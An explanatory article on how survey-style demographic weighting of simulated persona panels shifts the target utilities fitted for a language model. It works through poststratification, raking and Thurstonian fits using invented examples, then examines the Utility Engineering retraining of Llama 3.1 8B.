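# How demographic weighting of simulated citizens changes the target values fitted for a language model

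## Target utilities, simulated panels and survey weights

When researchers repeatedly ask a language model to choose between pairs of outcomes, its answers follow patterns. Researchers can summarize these patterns by giving each outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes the model tends to pick. Economists call such scores utilities. A developer who wants a model to have different utilities can choose target utilities and train the model towards them.

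One way to set target utilities is to have simulated people vote. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short profiles of imaginary Americans from census records, had a language model answer for each one, and trained a smaller model to match the pooled answers. Anyone who builds such a panel has to decide which population it represents, how to divide that population into groups and how much weight to give each group. Pollsters face the same decisions when they weight a survey, and they don't all make the same choices. The question is how much the target depends on these decisions rather than on the votes.

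### From choices to scores

Target utilities are fitted to forced choices. A prompt describes two outcomes, A and B, asks which the respondent would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as a reply. For example, A might be "the town opens a tram line" and B "the town cuts its property tax". The experimenter then asks again with the outcomes swapped, because a model without a real preference often picks the same letter both times. Averaging over the two orders turns such replies into an even split, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the resulting scores predicted held-out choices markedly better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each unusable reply as half a vote for each outcome.

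The step from choices to scores is almost a century old. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure things like the excellence of handwriting, for which no ruler exists. A judge who compares the same two specimens many times does not always give the same verdict, so Thurstone treated each impression as fluctuating around a typical value. The more often one specimen beats another, the further apart their typical values lie. In the version now in use, the utility of an outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², independently of the other outcomes, and the probability of preferring x to y is

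P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a distance into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Fitting this Thurstonian model means finding the means and variances that come closest to reproducing all the observed choices at once. If every variance equals 1, a pair that splits 60 to 40 puts the two means 0.36 apart, and a pair that splits 84 to 16 puts them 1.41 apart. Only the gaps carry information. Adding ten to every mean changes no probability, so analysts fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the means average zero.

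Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of them. They start with random pairs and fit the model. They then ask the next batch of questions about pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far, and refit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a fit of the same kind that used 12,500 comparisons for 500 outcomes and held every variance at 1.

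Thurstone built the law for a single judge. He extended it to groups, but warned that the extension is safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices". A politically divided panel is split in that way. Suppose 60 per cent of a panel ranks three outcomes x, y, z in that order, without hesitation, and 40 per cent ranks them in reverse. Every pair then splits 60 to 40. A model with equal variances can match the splits for x over y and y over z by putting each outcome 0.36 above the next. But it then has to put x 0.72 above z, which predicts a 69 to 31 split for that pair. Letting the variances differ does not fix this. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives the general result that an average of different people's Thurstonian preferences need not have the Thurstonian form. So a target utility fitted to a divided panel is an approximation even before anyone changes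 the weights.

### Why simulate the voters

A persona describes one fictitious person by age, sex, occupation, place of residence and perhaps political party. A language model receives this description and an instruction to answer as that person would, then chooses between two outcomes. The weighted fraction of the panel that prefers one outcome to the other, called the panel share, then replaces Thurstone's proportion of judgements.

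The appeal of simulated panels is partly political. Someone has to supply the target, and a developer who does so alone imposes private values on everyone who uses the model. Mazeika and colleagues looked instead to the citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people selected by lottery to resemble the population. Simulation is also more practical, because real assemblies are slow and expensive and probably wouldn't sit through thousands of paired questions, while personas cost next to nothing.

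Simulated citizens also don't resemble real people very well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a test against a real deliberative poll. The simulated citizens exchanged reasoned and varied arguments, but their opinions did not reliably match the population's. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares synthetic participants with adults in Chile, France and Brazil on the same policy choices. The synthetic participants covered a much narrower range of preferences, and their choices shifted with the position of a proposal and the wording of the prompt. Weights can't correct these errors because they only change how much each group counts. If the model is wrong about what members of a group want, the weighted answer contains the same error. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions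 of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) call a demographic match necessary but not sufficient for valid responses.

### Frame, cells and weights

Suppose a designer wants a target that reflects an invented town, and must decide whether the target should rank a tram line or a tax cut higher.

The frame is the list or dataset from which the designer draws the panel, so it determines who can be included. The residents' register holds every adult who lives in the town. The electoral roll leaves out foreign residents and, in this town, skews older. Either is a reasonable way to define "the town". The designer uses the register and generates 100 personas, but the software that writes them produces far too many graduates.

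The cells are the groups into which the designer sorts people. Age alone would give two cells, and so would education alone. Crossing them gives four:

| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20 personas, 14 for the tram; 25% of the register | 40 personas, 20 for the tram; 25% of the register |
| 50 and over | 10 personas, 3 for the tram; 35% of the register | 30 personas, 15 for the tram; 15% of the register |

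Without weights the tram wins by 52 votes to 48.

Poststratification gives each persona a weight equal to its cell's share of the reference population divided by that cell's share of the panel. The ten older non-graduates in the panel represent 35 per cent of the town, so each counts 3.5 times. Each older graduate counts 0.5 times, each younger non-graduate 1.25 times and each younger graduate 0.625 times. The weighted vote for the tram is 14 × 1.25 + 20 × 0.625 + 3 × 3.5 + 15 × 0.5 = 48 out of 100, so the tram now loses.

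This method needs a population figure for every cell and at least one persona in each. Often the designer has only totals: half the town is under 50, and 60 per cent has no degree. Raking works from totals alone, which is one reason why it is the most common weighting method in public opinion polling, according to Pew Research Center, in *How different weighting methods work* (2018). It scales the age groups to their correct totals, then scales the education groups to theirs, which knocks age slightly out of line again, and so repeats the cycle until both fit. In percentages of the total weight:

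| Step | Under 50, no degree | Under 50, degree | 50 and over, no degree | 50 and over, degree | All under 50 | All without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel as drawn | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Round 1, age | 16.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 29.2 |
| Round 1, education | 34.3 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 21.2 | 53.1 | 60 |
| Round 2, age | 32.3 | 17.7 | 27.4 | 22.6 | 50 | 59.7 |
| Round 2, education | 32.4 | 17.6 | 27.6 | 22.4 | 50.0 | 60 |
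| Register | 25 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 60 |

After two rounds of raking, the totals are right to within a tenth of a point, but the individual cells are still wrong. Younger non-graduates carry 32.4 per cent of the weight but make up 25 per cent of the town. More rounds would not help, because scaling whole rows and columns does not change the association between age and education. The odds ratio (the first cell times the fourth, divided by the second times the third) is 1.5 at every step of the raking, against 0.43 in the register. Older people in the panel are more likely than younger ones to hold a degree, whereas in the town they are less likely. The raked panel favours the tram by 51 to 49.

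The invented numbers are exaggerated. In *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, Kolenikov (2016) works through a hypothetical survey in which 1,500 respondents represent 28,500 university alumni, grouped by year and degree. Raking misses the true size of each of the four cells by only about 46 people. But Kolenikov also builds four different sets of weights for the survey and writes that each "can be considered reasonable". The sets a pollster can compute depend on what the pollster knows about the population and about the people who did not reply.

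A designer can also weight a panel without assigning explicit weights, through the way the personas are generated. Generating 35 older non-graduates in every hundred personas weights the panel, and so does choosing each persona's party by coin toss, as Mazeika and colleagues in effect did.

Unequal weights reduce precision. The effective sample size is the size of an equally weighted sample that would be as precise as the weighted one. Song and Hong compute it by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the poststratified panel of 100 personas, that is 100² / 176.9, or about 57. Most of the loss comes from the ten older non-graduates, who each have a weight of 3.5. Kolenikov advises having at least 50 respondents in every cell for this reason.

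The table below shows the town's vote under six weighting schemes. In the last row, the four cells have shares of 18, 24, 40 and 18 per cent, in the same order as in the raking table, and each kind of persona votes as before.

| Scheme | Panel share for the tram | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 52.0% | 100 |
| Register, age only | 50.8% | 96 |
| Register, education only | 54.0% | 70 |
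| Register, raked on both | 51.0% | 65 |
| Register, four cells poststratified | 48.0% | 57 |
| Electoral roll, four cells poststratified | 45.6% | 50 |

A pollster would call all of these a tie, since a sample of 57 has a margin of error of about 13 points. A larger simulated panel would remove most of that uncertainty, and the designer can generate 10,000 personas almost as easily as 100. If the personas in each cell kept voting in the same proportions, the margin would fall to about 1.3 points and the gap between 48 and 51 would not change.

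The personas in each cell vote the same way in all six rows, so any difference in the targets comes from the designer's choice of weights. A model trained on the fourth row would learn to prefer the tram and one trained on the fifth would learn to prefer the tax cut, although both weighting schemes are statistically defensible. If all four cells had leaned towards the tram, no set of weights could have reversed the majority, but the weights would still have changed its size and therefore the fitted gap in utility.

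### What direct evidence exists

No published study appears to have weighted the votes of one simulated panel under several schemes and refitted the target utility each time. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) comes closest. It used PRISM, a dataset in which real people from several countries scored chatbots' answers. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on data from all 1,394 raters with each comparison weighted equally, another on the same raters reweighted towards the make-up of the US adult population, and another on only 145 raters whose make-up approximated that population. Another model then judged the copies' answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of Americans had drawn up. Against the unweighted copy, the reweighted copy won 52.0 per cent of comparisons and the 145-rater copy won 61.8 per cent.

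So the composition of a pool of raters does affect the finished model, although reweighting alone changed it only a little. But these raters were real people, and the experiment changed how a chatbot answers without fitting scores over outcomes.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. Song and Hong measured how far one persona dataset departs from several official statistics. Pew weighted the same interviews by several methods and with different sets of variables. Each of these results covers only one step between a weighting scheme and a fitted target, so applying them to a target utility is an inference, and every step can introduce error. The arithmetic of the weights is more certain, because the panel share under any scheme follows exactly once the votes in each cell are known.

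## How a change of weights moves a fitted utility

New weights change the panel share, and the fit converts the new share into a new utility gap. The change in the share is easy to calculate and has a firm upper limit, but the resulting change in utility has no such limit. A small change in the votes can produce a large change in the target when a vote is nearly unanimous, or when someone calculates exchange rates from the fitted scores.

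### From cell votes to the panel share

Take one pair of outcomes, x and y. Each cell c has a share s(c), the fraction of its personas that prefer x, and a weight w(c). The weights add up to 1. The panel share is the weighted average

p = Σ w(c) s(c)

Now suppose the designer changes the weights and leaves every persona's vote alone. Some cells gain weight and others lose it, and the total gained equals the total lost because both sets of weights add up to 1. This total, d, is the total variation distance between the two sets: half the sum of the absolute differences, which runs from 0 to 1. The new panel share p′ differs from the old one by

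p′ − p = d × (G − L)

where G is the average share in the cells that gained weight, counting each cell by how much it gained, and L is the same average for the cells that lost weight. Neither average can lie above the highest cell share or below the lowest, so the two cannot be further apart than those extremes:

|p′ − p| ≤ d × (highest cell share − lowest cell share)

The actual change is often much smaller than the limit. In the invented town, going from no weights to four poststratified cells transfers 30 per cent of the weight from graduates to non-graduates. The tram's share ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 across the cells, so it could have lost up to 12 points. It lost only 4, because its share averaged 0.37 in the cells that gained weight and 0.50 among graduates.

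Song and Hong use a simpler form of the limit, in which the average of any answer scored from 0 to 1 can shift by at most d. They put d between one Korean persona dataset and the official population figures at under two percentage points. Their limit and the tighter one above both assume that the answers within each cell stay the same. This is always true when a designer reweights answers already collected, but it may not be when the designer generates a new panel or compares personas with real people.

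If a panel has two groups, and a fraction a of the first and b of the second prefer x, each point of weight moved from the second group to the first changes the panel share by a − b points. Moving ten points of weight therefore changes the share by 6 points when the groups differ by 60 points, and by 1 point when they differ by 10. So if a language model exaggerates how far the supporters of two parties disagree, it exaggerates the effect of party weights on the panel share by the same factor.

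### From the share to the utility gap

The Thurstonian formula gives a probability for any gap in utility. Running it backwards gives the gap that would produce a given panel share. If every variance equals 1,

μ(x) − μ(y) = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, also called the probit. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, call this kind of gap the "perfect-fit distance", because it is the gap at which the model reproduces the votes on that pair exactly. A fit over many pairs cannot always give every pair its perfect distance, but this is the value towards which each pair pulls.

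The curve is steeper towards the ends, so the same three points of panel share are worth more there:

| Panel share | Utility gap | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 to 0.93 | 1.81 to 2.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | 2.48 to 3.29 | 0.81 |

Shares below one half mirror these figures. The normal curve has little probability far from its centre, so the fitted utilities of the two outcomes have to move a long way apart there to account for a few more votes. The slope of the conversion from a share p to a utility difference is √2 divided by the height of the normal curve at Φ⁻¹(p). It is about 3.5 at an even split, 8 at a share of 0.90 and 53 at 0.99.

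In proportional terms, though, the gap changes more when the vote is close. Three more percentage points raise the gap by about 31 per cent when the share starts at 0.60, but by only 15 per cent when it starts at 0.90. A small shift can change which outcome comes out ahead only when the share is near 0.50. A designer who cares about the order of the outcomes should therefore check the close votes most carefully, and one who cares about the distances between them should check the lopsided votes too.

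At a share of exactly 0 or 1 the perfect-fit distance is infinite, which matters in practice for small panels. Mazeika and colleagues put each question to six simulated citizens, so the share could only be a multiple of one sixth. One more vote raises the gap from 0 to 0.61 when the six are evenly split, from 0.61 to 1.37 when they are split four to two, and from 1.37 to infinity when they are split five to one. Even if 90 per cent of the population preferred x, six citizens drawn at random would all choose it 53 per cent of the time. Comparisons with other outcomes usually keep the scores finite even when one pair is unanimous. Noothigattu and colleagues show that finite scores exist as long as a chain of wins leads from each outcome to every other outcome connected to it by comparisons. An outcome that never loses a vote breaks this condition, and its score can rise without limit.

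If the fit also estimates a variance for each outcome, the factor √2 becomes √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)). New weights can then change the variances as well as the means, so the same panel share can correspond to a different gap between the means. The examples below keep every variance at 1.

### Three votes under two schemes

In this invented example, a national panel has three groups. Group A supports one party, group B supports its rival, and group C supports neither. One weighting scheme gives them 50, 50 and 0 per cent, as a coin toss between the two parties would. The other gives them 28, 31 and 41 per cent. The panel votes on whether to build a railway or a motorway, whether to clean up rivers or build a stadium, and whether to lengthen the school year or shorten it. Each share is for the option named first.

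| Vote | A | B | C | Panel share, 50/50/0 | Panel share, 28/31/41 | Utility gap, 50/50/0 | Utility gap, 28/31/41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Rivers | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Longer school year | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.550 | 0.461 | 0.18 | −0.14 |

The distance between the schemes is large, at 0.41, but the railway loses only 3 points, even though A and B disagree about it more than about anything else in the table. The loss is small because Group C, at 0.55, lies between A and B and is close to their average of 0.62, weighted by how much weight each group lost. The loss still reduces the utility gap by about 30 per cent, because the gap was small to begin with.

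The vote on rivers hardly changes because all three groups want clean rivers. No two groups differ by more than 10 points, so this change of weights could move the share by at most 4.1 points.

The result for the school year reverses when C is included, because C votes almost as B does. A and B disagree slightly less about the school year than about the railway, so the size of their disagreement would have been a poor guide to which result was fragile.

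A panel built on the 50/50/0 scheme contains no one from group C, so reweighting it could not produce the other column. The designer would have to generate personas from group C and collect their votes.

### Results that no weights can reverse

A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest components, so if more than half of every cell prefers x, more than half of the panel prefers x under any weights. A designer can apply this unanimity test before choosing a weighting scheme. The rivers example passes the test. Conversely, if most of even one cell prefers y, a scheme that gives that cell enough weight will make y win, although such a scheme may be absurd.

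If a comparison passes the test, the same option wins whichever weights are used, but its margin can still vary. The panel share for the rivers can range from 0.85 to 0.95 depending on the weights, and the utility gap from 1.47 to 2.33.

The result also depends on how the designer defines the cells. In the invented town, 57 per cent of the personas without a degree want the tram, and those with a degree are evenly split. If education is the only attribute, no weights can put the tram behind. Splitting the cells by age as well separates out the older non-graduates, only 30 per cent of whom want the tram. The tram loses once they are weighted to their share of the register. A claim that no weights can reverse a result therefore applies only to the cells used. In a cell of ten personas, the share who want the tram can also fall on the wrong side of one half by chance.

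For a pair that fails the test, the useful number is the reversal weight, the weight at which the majority changes sides. With two groups, the panel is evenly split when w × a + (1 − w) × b = 0.5, where w is the weight of the group whose share is a. Solving for w gives

w* = (0.5 − b) / (a − b)

This lies between 0 and 1 only if the groups are on opposite sides. If A and B were the only groups, A would need a third of the weight for the railway to win and 40 per cent for the longer school year to win.

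The formula extends to more groups if the designer keeps some of the weights in a fixed ratio. For example, A and B, at equal weights, can be treated as one group with a share of 0.55 for the longer school year, and C as the other with a share of 0.35. The majority then reverses when C's weight reaches (0.5 − 0.55) / (0.35 − 0.55), or 25 per cent. A designer who believes that C makes up between 35 and 45 per cent of the population can therefore tell which side has the majority without settling the exact figure, but one who believes it is between 20 and 30 per cent cannot.

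Even without such an assumption, the limit on the shift rules out a reversal when the change of weights is small enough. Under the 50/50/0 scheme, the railway's share is 10 points above one half and its cell shares span 60 points, so no scheme within a distance of 10/60, or about 0.17, can bring its share below one half.

### When the fit overrules the majority

So far we have considered each pair of outcomes separately. A target utility has to give each outcome a single score, and with three or more outcomes, those scores can rank a pair against the majority's preference.

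Suppose a panel chooses between a swimming pool, a park and a car park. One group, with 60 per cent of the weight, always prefers the pool to both alternatives. The other group, with 40 per cent, always prefers both alternatives to the pool. In each group, 95 per cent prefer the park to the car park. The pool therefore beats each alternative by 60 to 40. Yet a Thurstonian fit with equal variances, and equally many comparisons of each pair, gives the park a utility 0.22 higher than the pool's. The park's 95 to 5 win over the car park raises its score, and the pool has no win of that size. The first group needs about 66 per cent of the weight before the fitted target ranks the pool first, although it wins the direct vote between pool and park with anything over 50 per cent. The reversal weight for the panel's majority can therefore differ considerably from the one for the fitted order.

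*Differential Voting* (2026) describes the same general pattern for the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to Thurstone's but uses the logistic curve instead of the normal one. The fit follows the majority for a single pair, but across many pairs it behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the total number of pairwise votes it wins. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that models in a broad class that includes Thurstone's sometimes override a coherent majority ranking. They don't regard this as a pathology, because it lets the fit reflect a strong preference elsewhere.

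The fitted utility also depends on which questions are asked. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the votes fit no single scale, the Bradley–Terry fit is a compromise in which each pair counts according to how often the experimenter asked about it. The same algebra applies to a Thurstonian fit by maximum likelihood. In the example, asking about the pool and the park ten times as often as about the other pairs puts the pool back on top by 0.28, with no change in anyone's votes or weight. Mazeika and colleagues ask more about pairs whose scores are close. New weights change which pairs are close, so a designer who repeats the procedure under another weighting scheme will probably ask different questions too. Comparing the two targets would then mix the effect of the weights with the effect of the questions.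 Reusing one fixed set of comparisons avoids that problem.

A ranking that every cell shares is safer under reweighting than one that only a majority shares, but it can still be reversed. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that one outcome scores at least as high as another if it wins their direct comparison and also collects more wins and fewer losses against every third outcome. A large enough panel will meet that condition when each cell's votes follow its own utility scale, all the cells put x above y, and the experimenter asks about every pair equally often. The guarantee does not cover panels that are asked about some pairs more often than others. Fitting each cell separately and finding x above y every time is not enough either. Noothigattu and colleagues show that two sets of votes can each give a fit with x ahead while the combined votes give a fit with y ahead. This can happen when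 the cells' own fits are already compromises, so the designer should test for unanimity in the votes rather than in the fits.

Their guarantee also applies to scores that can be set separately for each outcome. A trained model has less freedom because it computes its scores from an internal representation of the outcomes. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study reward models, which score a language model's responses and are also trained on pairwise choices. They represent each option as a point in space and require the score to be a polynomial of limited degree in the point's coordinates. In their construction, two voters with unequal weights disagree about every pair of options except one, and the two options in that pair are very close together. The best-fitting polynomial agrees with the voter who has more weight on every disputed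 pair. As a result, it slopes the wrong way between the two close options and gives a lower score to the one both voters prefer.

The same failure can occur in small neural networks with bounded parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy recover unanimity for linear scores only in an idealised case, where the comparisons point in all directions equally and the options in each pair are equally far apart. Nobody has shown that the failure occurs when a developer trains a language model on a panel's votes, and a large model is far more flexible than these constructions. Still, a preference that holds in the target under every weighting of the panel may not hold in the trained model, so the model needs to be checked separately.

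### Averaging votes or averaging utilities

The calculation so far pools the votes and then converts the result into a utility gap. A designer could also convert each cell's votes into a gap and then take the weighted average of the gaps. Because the normal curve is not a straight line, the two orders give different answers:

√2 × Φ⁻¹( Σ w(c) s(c) ) is not in general equal to Σ w(c) × √2 × Φ⁻¹( s(c) )

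For the railway under the 50/50/0 scheme, pooling first gives a gap of 0.36 and fitting first gives 0.54. The order can also change which option wins. Suppose 40 per cent of the panel belongs to a group that chooses the railway 99 times in 100, and the rest choose it 15 times in 100. The pooled vote for the railway is 48.6 per cent, so the motorway wins by a gap of 0.05. Fitting each group first gives gaps of 3.29 in favour of the railway and 1.47 against it, and their weighted average favours the railway by 0.44.

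Both procedures are in use. Noothigattu and colleagues contrast two projects. In one, on kidney exchange, researchers asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney and fitted a single model to everyone's answers. In the other, for a food charity, researchers fitted a separate model for each stakeholder and combined the models with a Borda count.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by a pooled fit a "mythical user". This user's utilities best explain the votes but may not match those of any real person. The paper examines how much average utility a developer can lose by serving this user instead of the real ones. In its model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how sharply people's choices respond to a difference in utility. If each person casts one vote and β is large, then for every method of combining the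 votes there is some population where the method achieves at most about 2/β of the best possible average utility. Adding voters doesn't help, because a single vote contains too little information about how much the voter cares.

Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that one vote from each of many people reveals the average probability of choosing one option over another. Ranking by average utility instead requires the average difference in utility between the options, and the two measures can produce opposite rankings. Asking each person the same question several times solves the problem. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. However, people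 rarely have the patience to answer repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao cite a public website for comparing chatbots where 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

Personas have no such limits, so a designer can put one question to the same persona a hundred times, but what the repetitions would measure is less clear. In Thurstone's model, a judge who always gives the same verdict sees a large difference between the two specimens. A language model that always gives the same answer for a persona may only be following a stereotype, so its consistency need not show how strongly a real person like that would care. The problem is worse for cells. A share of 0.99 in a cell can mean that its members care a great deal, or that nearly all of them have the same mild preference, and fitting each cell separately treats both cases as a large utility.

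That is a fair reason to pool the votes first, which gives each persona a vote of fixed size however strong its preference is. The argument for averaging utilities is that strength of preference should count, but a designer who accepts it needs better evidence of strength than a cell's share provides.

The order of the steps also affects how far a change of weights can move the result. If the designer pools votes, the panel share cannot shift by more than the distance between the two weighting schemes. If the designer averages gaps instead, the largest possible shift is that distance times the spread between the cells' gaps, and this spread has no upper limit. If the enthusiastic group in the example chose the railway 999 times in 1,000 instead of 990, the pooled vote would rise by less than half a percentage point, but the average gap would double, from 0.44 to 0.87. A few answers in one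 nearly unanimous cell would then affect the result more than a substantial change in the weights.

### Why exchange rates move more than rankings

Researchers also use fitted utilities to ask how many units of one good are worth one unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues include outcomes that differ only in quantity and fit a curve for each good X,

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, a is the slope of the curve and b is the utility of a single unit. The logarithm makes each doubling of the quantity add the same amount of utility. They drop any good whose scores depart too far from its curve. To find how many units of X equal one unit of another good Y, set the two utilities equal and solve for N:

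N = exp( (b_Y − b_X) / a_X )

The weights change the numerator, which is the utility gap between one unit of Y and one unit of X. A ranking changes only when this gap changes sign, but the exchange rate responds exponentially to any change in the gap. If the gap grows by 0.1, the rate is multiplied by exp(0.1/a_X). If the two curves have different slopes, the rate also depends on how many units of Y are being traded, so no single rate applies to all quantities.

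Suppose the panel of groups A, B and C votes on one nursery place against one parking space, and splits exactly as it did over the railway. The gap is 0.36 under one scheme and 0.25 under the other, and the nursery place wins both times. The number of parking spaces that equal one nursery place depends on how steeply utility rises with the number of parking spaces. These figures are invented as well:

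| Panel members who prefer ten parking spaces to one | Slope a | Parking spaces per nursery place, 50/50/0 | Parking spaces per nursery place, 28/31/41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.10 | 36 | 12 |
| 66% | 0.25 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 1.43 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The exchange rate is stable when nearly everyone prefers more parking spaces to fewer, but if the panel barely responds to quantity, the curve is almost flat and a 3-point change in one vote cuts the rate to a third of its value. The slope is fixed in the table, but it also comes from votes and can change with the weights. If it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 and the gap stayed at 0.36, the rate would rise from 4.2 to 6.0.

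A modest majority can therefore produce a large exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If both curves had a slope of 0.25, a 66 to 34 split between one Japanese life and one American life would produce a tenfold rate.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured how exchange rates change with the task a model is performing, though no one seems to have measured how they change with panel weights. They had five language models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task at all, and fitted a separate set of utilities each time. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, where 1 means an identical order, but the exchange rates were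 much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for the most volatile 5% of pairs it was more than 38 times the lowest.

Those factors do not carry over to panel weights, partly because the cause was different. Trhlik and colleagues also define the exchange rate without a logarithmic curve, as the ratio of two mean utilities after setting the utility of "no change" to zero. Such a ratio becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, and a rate from a logarithmic curve becomes unstable when the curve is almost flat. In both cases, a few extreme values can dominate an average. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates how many tokens a model would give up for one unit of environmental benefit, reports medians for that reason.

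## The simulated US assembly used to retrain Llama 3.1 8B

The panels in the earlier examples were invented, but Mazeika and colleagues built a working one with six simulated Americans per question. They used its votes to retrain Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They describe the panel in enough detail for a reader to list most of the choices that set its weights, but they give reasons for very few of those choices.

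### How the panel voted and the model learned

The experiment used 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues turned 12,746 of these pairs into questions. For each question, they drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, and added a political party to each profile. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, then answered as each of the six people, producing 76,476 votes in total.

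Mazeika and colleagues call this panel a citizen assembly, but it worked more like an opinion poll. They recommend assemblies as a way to reach consensus on contentious issues, and members of a real assembly hear evidence and argue before they decide. The simulated citizens voted without discussing anything with each other, and the researchers used the vote count in place of a consensus.

The experimenters didn't fit a utility scale to these votes before training. They trained the 8B model on the shares directly. For each of 10,196 training questions, the loss was

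−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where p is the panel share for the outcome labelled A, and P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model replies "A" or "B". This loss is smallest when P(A) equals p. If five of the six citizens choose option A, training pushes the model towards answering "A" five times in six. A second term in the loss penalises changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary instruction-following text, which helps it keep its general abilities. The target utility is therefore implicit in this experiment. It is whatever scale best summarises the shares, and new weights would move it by changing those shares.

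### What 90.6 per cent agreement measures

Mazeika and colleagues held out 2,550 questions for testing. The 8B model's answers matched the panel's majority on 73.2 per cent of them before training and on 90.6 per cent afterwards.

The test score measures how well the model fits the panel, because the test labels come from the same kind of panel as the training data. A panel of nine Republicans to every Democrat, or one drawn entirely from Ohio, could have produced an equally good score. The result shows that the training method works, but not that the panel was the right one. The experiment did not measure what values any real population accepts, although AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a summary from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, reports "improved alignment with broadly accepted social values".

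Some of the starting 73.2 per cent agreement probably comes from outcomes that hardly anyone disputes. Some may also come from using a model of the same family to answer for every citizen, since Mazeika and colleagues find that the utilities of larger models tend to converge. They don't report how often Llama 3.3 70B agrees with the panel when it answers without a persona. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the target came from the citizens' profiles and how much from the model.

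The final figure gives some indication of how many questions a change of weights might reverse. If 60 per cent of all the personas this procedure could have generated prefer x to y, six drawn at random will give x a majority 54 per cent of the time, tie 28 per cent of the time and give y a majority 18 per cent of the time. Even a model that always predicted the true majority preference could match only about 68 per cent of such labels, if a coin toss settles the ties. For the model to reach 90.6 per cent overall, no more than about 30 per cent of the test questions can have been split 60 to 40 or closer. Mazeika and colleagues state no rule for ties. If they dropped tied questions, the limit becomes 38 per cent of those that remained.

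So most of the votes were fairly lopsided. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, an outcome that more than 75 per cent of all personas prefer must have a majority in both parties, because one party can supply at most 50 of those 75 points. Changing the balance between the two parties could not reverse the result for such a pair. This is an inference from the published percentages, and counting the pairs above 75 per cent would require the votes themselves. The inference also doesn't cover people who support neither party, since the panel had none.

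Mazeika and colleagues also report a political result. They fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals and compressed them into a two-dimensional map. Most language models sit close together on the map, while the retrained model sits apart, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in political bias. But a panel that is half Democrat and half Republican will tend to pull a model towards some point between the parties, whatever the public thinks. A 60 to 40 panel would presumably have pulled it to a different point, and that move could also have been interpreted as a reduction in bias.

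The target also had limited influence on the model's open-ended answers. When asked questions such as which painting it would save from a fire, the original model named the outcome with its own highest utility 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30.0 per cent for the retrained model and its own highest-utility outcome. A change in demographic weights that clearly alters the model's forced choices could therefore affect its open-ended answers much less.

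### The choices that set the weights

| Choice | What Mazeika and colleagues did | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Residents of the United States | None for using one country |
| Sampling frame | Public records from the 2023 American Community Survey | Makes the panel demographically representative |
| Attributes | Age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status, state | None for this selection |
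| Survey weights | Not mentioned | None |
| Minimum age | Not mentioned | None |
| Party | Democrat or Republican, equally likely | None |
| Link between party and other attributes | No link | None |
| Instructions about party | Democrats not far left, Republicans not moderate | None |
| Panel size | Six profiles per question, one equal vote each | None |

The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, note that language models stood in for human participants, and concede that the assembly reflects "certain demographic and cultural limitations". A reader can't tell from these general caveats which choice matters most.

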